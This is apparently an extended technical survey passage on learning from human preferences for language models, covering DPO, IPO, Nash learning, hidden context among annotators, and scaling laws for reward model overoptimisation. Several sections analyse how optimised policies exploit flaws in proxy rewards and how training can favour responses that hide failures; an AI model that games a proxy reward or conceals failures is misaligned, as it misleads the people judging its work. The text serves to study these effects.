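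DPO and CPL do not need a separate reward model or the reinforcement learning that follows it. They still need a formula for how annotators choose, and if it is wrong, the error directly affects the policy. For example, on the grid where every move has a reward of −1, annotators who choose by partial return are indifferent between any two segments of equal length. CPL would fit equal advantages to all moves and train the agent to move at random. A reward model fitted to the same choices could at least recover the reward for each move if some segments end early, and reinforcement learning could then find the goal.

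Annotators' false beliefs also carry over. The annotator who valued a log with a hidden failure at −2 and one with an open failure at −4 would pick the hidden failure 88% of the time. If the two logs are equally likely under the reference policy, the target policy for DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ favours the hidden failure by odds of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million to 1. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model and the same $\beta$ has the same target.

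Human judgements are also still expensive, which can lead researchers to train a network to predict them after all. Hejna and colleagues had so few comparisons in their experiment with human choices that they first trained a network to predict the annotators' preferences between whole segments, then used its predictions to label more pairs for CPL. Assmus and colleagues suggest a similar network to reduce SP3O's need for constant feedback, and they acknowledge that it might have the same problems as a reward model.

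## When preferences do not fit a single score

A reward model gives each response one number, and DPO does so implicitly. Some preferences can't be expressed this way. Even if each annotator's preferences can, their combined choices may not fit any single score.

### What a reward function requires

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered a person who ranks prospects, meaning outcomes and lotteries over outcomes. They proved that some utility function reproduces her ranking, by expected utility, exactly when her preferences meet four conditions:

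1. *Completeness.* For any two prospects, she prefers one or is indifferent. Being unable to compare them is not indifference.
2. *Transitivity.* If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
3. *Independence.* If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.
4. *Continuity.* If she ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

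A limit on harm can violate independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one is preferred. Suppose a developer wants the most useful chatbot that gives dangerous advice in at most 1% of conversations. Chatbot A has a usefulness of 5 and a risk of 1%, and chatbot B has a usefulness of 10 and a risk of 2%, so the developer prefers A. Now suppose half of all conversations go to a third system that refuses every request and so has zero usefulness and zero risk. With this system, A's averages fall to 2.5 and 0.5%, and B's fall to 5 and 1%. Both now meet the limit, so the developer prefers B. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a similar example to show why some goals with constraints don't reduce to a single reward.

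Completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options, can fail when values conflict. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy, which some philosophers consider incomparable, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward can't encode such goals. An annotator who has to pick between a just response and a merciful one will still choose, and the reward model will be trained to give the chosen response a higher score.

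A utility function $u$ scores an entire history, whereas reinforcement learning adds up rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues prove that this requires a fifth condition. Each possible step $t$ must have a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two futures $A$ and $B$,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where $t \cdot A$ is the future $A$ with step $t$ in front of it. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, as discounting does, but it can't reverse it. If a person meets all five conditions, some reward for each step, together with a discount factor that may vary between steps, reproduces her preferences. Otherwise none does. For a plain sum without discounting, $\gamma(t)$ must always be 1, which corresponds to the additivity condition in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022).

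Someone who wants two emails to use the same spelling, whether British or American, violates the fifth condition. Which spelling she prefers in the second email depends on the first, so no fixed reward for the second email's spelling can express her preference. David Abel and colleagues published an example with the same structure in 2021. Including the first email's spelling in the state solves the problem. A language model's state already contains the earlier text, so this failure mainly concerns agents that see less than their full history.

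### Preference cycles

A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A score that matched these majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

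If the first group makes up 34% of annotators and the others 33% each, A gets the highest score. Without a KL penalty, the best policy then always outputs A, although 66% of annotators prefer C to A. If the second group makes up 34% instead, the best policy always outputs B. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example of how sensitive reward maximisation can be to the mix of annotators.

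*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the term "preference collapse" for what happens when a policy settles on one response and ignores minority preferences. A KL penalty limits the collapse here because the scores are nearly equal. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response the same probability, the optimal policy outputs A about 38% of the time and C about 29%.

Such examples show that cycles are possible but don't show that they are common. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long disputed whether individual people have cyclical preferences.

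### Score gaps without a limit

Unanimous choices cause a different problem. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that if annotators always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match their choices only with an infinite gap between the two responses' scores.

The KL penalty cannot keep the policy close to the reference policy when annotators always prefer one response to another. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the penalty is very strong, with $\beta = 10$. If annotators prefer the first response 90% of the time, the score gap is 2.2 and the ideal policy outputs that response 55% of the time. If they prefer it 99% of the time, the gap is 4.6 and the policy outputs it 61% of the time. If they always prefer it, the gap is infinite and the policy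 outputs it 100% of the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Small samples make unanimity common. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that regularising the reward model partly protects ordinary RLHF by keeping the scores finite, and that DPO loses this protection.

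They trace the problem to the log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model and propose a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of responses that annotators compare, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\Psi(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, this objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. These log-odds rise by 2.3 when a response's win rate goes from 99% to 99.9%, but by only 0.4 when it goes from 50% to 60%.

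Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets $\Psi(q) = q$, so the policy maximises its win rate, which can't exceed 1. In the unanimous case, the IPO policy outputs the preferred response with probability $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 51% at $\beta = 10$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. Developers can train it directly on comparisons by minimising the average of

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

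The difference between the two logarithms has a finite target of $1/(2\beta)$. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the difference grows.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a choice among three responses. Each pair had been compared once, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. DPO converged on always choosing A at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They did not test language models.

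*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of compared responses. As with DPO and CPL, the probability of a response that nobody compared can therefore drift far from its value under the reference policy. The proof that IPO has a unique solution excludes this case by assuming that the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce.

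IPO can't represent a cycle either, because a response's average win rate is still a single score. That score also depends on which responses annotators see. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the IPO policy as an explicit function of the win rates, the reference policy and the sampling distribution $\mu$. The same annotators' preferences can therefore lead to different policies if they compare different responses.

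### Annotators who disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators value response A at 1 and response B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The mean value is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. If each annotator picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A's fitted score is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than B's, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal policy outputs A 98% of the time.

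These choices don't contain the information needed to do better. If the minority valued A at 0.95 instead of 0, everyone would still make the same choices, but the mean values would be 0.98 for A and 0.94 for B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by mean value from error-free choices like these, even with unlimited data.

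*Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF* uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. In one of its examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students. Most of these students prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly and greatly harms the students who need the money.

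#### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted score ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the alternatives. With more than two responses, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. At the best fit, the reward model's average predicted win rate for each response equals its actual average win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. The small regularisation term in their proof doesn't change this order.

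Suppose the annotators above also compare A and B with a third response, C, which everyone values at 0.5:

| Response | Win rates against the other two | Average win rate | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.94 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0.50 |

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed her mind about A and B. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40%, and A would have the highest score again. Borda count is known in voting theory for rewarding this kind of misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have the same incentive in RLHF.

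Ranking responses by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by mean value if annotators' deviations from the mean are independent, follow the same distribution for every response, and meet a mild technical condition. In the example, people disagree much more about A than about B, so the two rankings may differ.

Mean value is also a debatable goal. It requires comparing how strong different people's preferences are, and it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this could help the low-income students but would be dangerous in other settings.

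### How much average value RLHF can lose

Annotators' errors can reveal how strongly they feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person assigns every response a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and picks A over B with probability $\sigma\big(k\,[u(A) - u(B)]\big)$. A larger $k$ means fewer errors. At $k = 10$, the majority in the original two-response example picks A only 73% of the time because it barely prefers A, while the minority almost always picks B. B therefore wins 56% of all comparisons. A wins most comparisons only when $k$ is above about 16.

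Strong preferences count for less than they should because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. At $k = 10$, a person with a preference of 0.1 picks her favourite 23 percentage points more often than chance, so ten such people shift the expected count by 2.3 votes. One person with a preference of 1 in the opposite direction shifts it by only 0.5 votes, although her preference is as strong as theirs combined.

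Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a method's *distortion*, which is the best achievable mean value divided by the mean value of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. With unlimited comparisons and a large $k$, they prove approximately the following bounds:

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least $k/2$ | At least $k/2$ |
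| RLHF and DPO | Between $k$ and $k^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $k$, or without bound |
| Nash learning | $k/2$ | $k/2$ |

The bound for any method applies when there are many possible responses. At $k = 10$, Nash learning guarantees at least a fifth of the best achievable mean value.

The exponential loss arises when annotators mostly compare responses with one that the policy can rarely produce. Suppose $k = 10$ and nearly everyone values response A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while 0.02% of people value B at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all comparisons are against C, and C nearly always wins. B beats C slightly more often than A does because the minority strongly prefers B, so the reward model scores B above A. If the reference policy almost never outputs C, the KL limit keeps C rare, and the policy must mainly choose between A and B. RLHF picks B, which has a mean value of 0.0002,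 compared with 0.1 for A.

This example requires C to appear in comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as A or B. In practice, developers often collect comparisons of responses from the reference policy or similar models. When the responses come from the reference policy itself, the distortion can be about $k$, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether it can be much worse.

### Learning a distribution of scores

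Developers can keep some of the disagreement by fitting a range of scores to each response. In one version of this method, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, so that

$$P(y_A \succ y_B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 2 and 1, the predicted share choosing $y_A$ is 92% if both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% if both are 2. A second version, the categorical model, gives each response a probability for each of several fixed scores.

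They tested the method on a dataset in which half the annotators' choices concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, and gave the reward model no labels to distinguish them. In the normal version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the method had detected the hidden context.

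They also checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards:

| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful response | Matched annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
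| Categorical, both, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises responses that do badly under either objective. Scoring by the mean did worse than the standard method. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared scores for existing responses and did not train a chatbot on them. Choosing such a low percentile also decides whose objections count. This seems sensible for dangerous advice, but on matters of taste it could let a small group veto a response that most people like.

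### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a network that takes two responses and predicts how many people would prefer the first. Such a pairwise model can represent cycles, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies as a decisive advantage over the usual formulas. But it doesn't say which response is best, so training needs a new goal:

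$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player of a game can gain by changing strategy alone. When the groups in the cycle contain 34%, 33% and 33% of annotators, the policy outputs A and C 34% of the time each and B 32% of the time. Moving one percentage point of annotators between groups changes each of these probabilities by at most two points.

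In training, the policy and an opponent each generate a response. The policy's reward is the predicted probability that people prefer its response, with a KL penalty. In the main version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this algorithm converges to the equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash variants on summarisation, varying how much of the reference policy they blended into the opponent. A large language model judge preferred the best variant to an RLHF baseline 60% of the time, but preferred the worst variant with a blended opponent only 28% of the time. The researchers say they meant to show that the method works in practice, not that it is better than RLHF. The two approaches also used different learned models, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

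Nash learning doesn't necessarily protect minorities. In the example where 60% prefer A and everyone chooses without error, A beats both B and C, so the Nash policy always outputs A, with a mean value of 0.6. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, RLHF without a KL penalty picks B, with a mean value of 0.94. RLHF therefore does better for this population, although Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee.

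Nash learning also requires an opponent's response for every comparison, and the pairwise model gives developers no standalone score for tracking quality. But the model's predictions depend less on which responses annotators compared. Munos and colleagues expect this to let developers keep updating the same model as they collect new data, although a model trained on limited data will still be less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

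### Preferences as evidence of values

A more fundamental objection is that even a perfect model of preferences would be the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what people value, but satisfying them is not the goal. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the position they criticise as three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent values, that rationality means maximising preference satisfaction, and that aligning AI with preference data makes it safe.

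Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between judging something as good of its kind and preferring it all things considered. An annotator can say which of two phishing emails is more convincing and still wish the model had written neither. A reward model trained only on her choice has no data to separate these judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving AI systems defined social roles, with standards that people with different values could agree on, instead of trying to match people's combined preferences.

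Bowling and colleagues offer a partial defence of scalar rewards. Psychologists have found that people's choices violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions in many ways, but a person can have a coherent goal and still make inconsistent choices in pursuing it. This supports using reward to express a goal, but it doesn't show that developers can recover the goal from those choices.

A single score also has a practical justification. A chatbot has to respond even when helpfulness and safety conflict, so its training will settle the trade-off whether or not anyone has written it down. Fitting one reward model to mixed data settles it by Borda count. Developers could instead train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this works only if the dataset records which objective each annotator was judging.

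## Measuring the gap between proxy and true reward

To find where overoptimisation begins, researchers have to compare the proxy score with the true score at many levels of optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements for this would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which the researchers could query as often as they liked.

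### The gold-model experiment

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The experiment treated its scores as the truth and had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 policy, already trained on demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the one with the higher score always won. This gave 100,000 comparisons without noise, of which 10% were kept for testing.
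3. Gao and colleagues fitted proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to these comparisons.
4. They optimised the policy against each proxy and recorded both scores along the way.

They optimised in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The second was *best-of-n sampling*, which samples $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the policy unchanged, and a larger $n$ means stronger optimisation.

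For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked these responses:

| $n$ | Selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as $n$ grows, while the gold score fluctuates. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises and then falls in a smooth curve.

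### The fitted curves

The curves use the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one as the measure of optimisation. For best-of-n, a formula from Stiennon and colleagues gives it directly:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ sampling and the original policy, let $u$ be the probability that a response sampled from the policy scores lower than a given one, and assume no ties. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ draws can be the best and the other $n-1$ must score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ for the best draw is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for $n = 10$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n =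 60{,}000$.

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They set the initial policy's average gold score to zero and found that these formulas fitted the later scores:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $a$ measures how much the policy gains at first, and $b$ measures how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain.

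The peak is where the derivative is zero, which means $a - 2bd = 0$ for best-of-n and $a - b\log d - b = 0$ for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-n (the numbers are invented). The gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which is reached by choosing the best of about 147 responses. With 60,000 responses, the score drops to 0.66, and with about 24 million it would be back at zero. For reinforcement learning with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55, and returns to zero at a KL divergence of about 403.

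Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at the starting point, so it probably fails for very small $d$, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in line with $d$.

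### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and those scores declined more slowly. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ could be held constant across proxy sizes, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect because it appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 106 and raises the peak gold score from 1.48 to 1.86.

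More comparisons also helped, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, so the experiment produced no formula for the effect of data.

In a comparison of only two sizes, policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

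Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't change its gold score. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so an amount that is safe under one method can be excessive under the other. The two methods' results looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

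### Checks against human judgement

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model. In the riddle, it scores the pothole above the sponge, although most people would call the sponge the right answer. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people's preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that reward models may resemble each other in ways that make the synthetic results misleading.

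Studies with human judges find the same rise and fall. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, then asked annotators to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the annotators' preferences. When the researchers used ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts overlapping words, to pick the best of $n$ summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

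Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient for InstructGPT and had people rate the responses. Ratings were best with a coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor both without a penalty and with a coefficient of 2. This is consistent with ratings peaking at intermediate values, but it doesn't show why they were poor at either extreme.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared human annotators with simulated ones. When people supplied the comparisons, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued. When GPT-4 supplied them from a single prompt, the win rate didn't fall, even though GPT-4 agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). It did fall when the comparisons came from 13 different simulated annotators, with a quarter of the choices flipped at random. Noisy labels thus seem to make overoptimisation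 easier to trigger, but they aren't necessary for it, since it also occurred with the gold model's noiseless labels.

Not every study finds that true reward falls with more optimization. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) trained models in one language with reward models from another and found no clear relation between KL divergence and win rate, using judges that included people. The training runs may not have gone far enough to show a drop.

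These studies support the general shape of the 2022 curves. They don't test the formulas, which would take many more human judgements.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and related methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose loss drops to zero once the model favours the preferred response by a large enough margin. They ran each method at seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

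For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The model had not yet seen any comparison twice, so this was not ordinary overfitting from repeated examples. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined almost at once. IPO declined less than the other two methods, which is consistent with Azar and colleagues' argument about unlimited score gaps, and it showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

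The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which formula is right. The judge was again a language model, GPT-4.

In a toy task, Rafailov and colleagues also found that all three methods moved probability onto responses that nobody had compared. The losses don't determine how much probability those responses should get.

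### How much optimisation the data can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses how far developers should optimise given the number of comparisons they have, a question for which the 2022 experiment gave no formula.

Their theory assumes that each possible response's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any given prompt, a share $p$ of all responses is relevant, and the policy picks one of these. Its gain over a reference policy that ignores the rewards has two limits.

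- A policy with a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is proportional to $d$, like the early part of the best-of-n curve.
- $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can at best find the highest reward among these. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average.

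Together, these give

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where the 1 allows for falling back on an average response. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons and a good proxy, a policy can get within a constant factor of this limit.

The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p = 0.01$, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most $2.5\sigma$ and a useful KL divergence of about 3. A million comparisons raise these limits to $4.5\sigma$ and about 10. Optimising past these limits brings no further gain and may do harm.

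To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels had no noise, and about 95–96% when noise had changed a third of them. Results were similar when they reweighted the responses to imitate the ideal policy of KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

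The experiment clearly rules out gains that grow in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. It is weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. $\log M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the two curves look much alike over such a short range. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better.

These results mostly extend the 2022 curves. They confirm the early growth in proportion to $d$ and supply the missing rule for data. They also imply that the infinite initial slope of the reinforcement learning formula is wrong, as Gao and colleagues suspected. However, the theoretical limit levels off without falling, so it doesn't describe the decline after the peak. The experiment fitted the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on how far to optimise rests mainly on the theory. The experiment also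 didn't use human labels or train a policy, which Aouad and colleagues name as next steps.

### Accuracy as a guide to robustness

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it correctly predicts held-out choices. The 2022 experiment offered weak evidence that this is reasonable, because proxies with the same error on test comparisons seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, regardless of their size and training data.

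Later work has mostly found a weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce different policies. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation for DPO and SLiC between the implied reward's classification accuracy and policy quality. For IPO, they found a weak relation, but it came entirely from larger models being better at both.

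Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where the more accurate reward model was worse to train on. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and write which is better. Some learned by imitation to give only the verdict, while others learned by reinforcement learning to reason first. The reasoning models agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on human-written stories. The researchers then trained policies with an online version of DPO, in which the reward model keeps judging new pairs from the current policy.

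In seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold model than those trained with reasoning judges. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual Elo scale, although only five of the eight differences were clearly above zero. After their peak, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges. A reasoning judge saved partway through its training had an accuracy of 79.2% but trained a better policy than the finished judge, which had an accuracy of 82.3%.

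Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy, which agrees with the 2022 finding on proxy size. Policy size seemed to matter more than it did in 2022. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps, the next largest after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of training at 460. But the 2022 result concerned the KL divergence at the peak, and a larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues don't have reliable enough KL measurements to tell whether this explains the difference.

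The weak point is again the gold model, which was a verdict-only model from the same family, trained on stories ranked by Reddit votes, and so may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a top-rated policy began with the same line. A different language model compared the best stories from both kinds of training and preferred those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage.

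## Why optimising a proxy can lower true reward

A reward model can be accurate on most of the responses a policy generates and still lead training to a worse policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. The true reward is the probability that the response is acceptable to the user. The proxy score gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature, such as an authoritative tone.

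| Response | Acceptability | Proxy score | Reference policy | Policy at $\beta = 0.1$ | Policy at $\beta = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.62 | 49% | 77% | 31% |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% | 19% | 0% |
| Poor | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 4% | 69% |
| Average acceptability | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The last two columns come from the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. At $\beta = 0.1$, training mainly moves probability from the mediocre response to the good one, because their scores differ by 0.14. The poor response scores only 0.02 higher than the good one, which raises its odds relative to the good one by a factor of 1.2. At $\beta = 0.005$, the same difference raises those odds by a factor of 55, enough to make up for the poor response's rarity.

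As the penalty weakens, average acceptability rises to a peak of 0.86 near $\beta = 0.035$ and then declines. Below about $\beta = 0.008$, the policy is worse than before training. Without a penalty, it always gives the poor response.

The correlation between proxy score and acceptability is 0.88 among the reference policy's responses, so a developer who tested the reward model on them would see little reason to worry.

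### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the relationship between a measure and a goal. These four often occur together.

The *regressional* effect arises because selecting for high scores also selects for error. Suppose quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. A response that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. Best-of-n sampling still improves the responses, but half of the apparent gain is error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes this as the easiest effect to correct, using Bayes' rule to estimate quality from the score. In this example, the correction would halve every score's distance from the average, which wouldn't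 change which response ranks highest. It helps only if developers know which scores are noisier than others.

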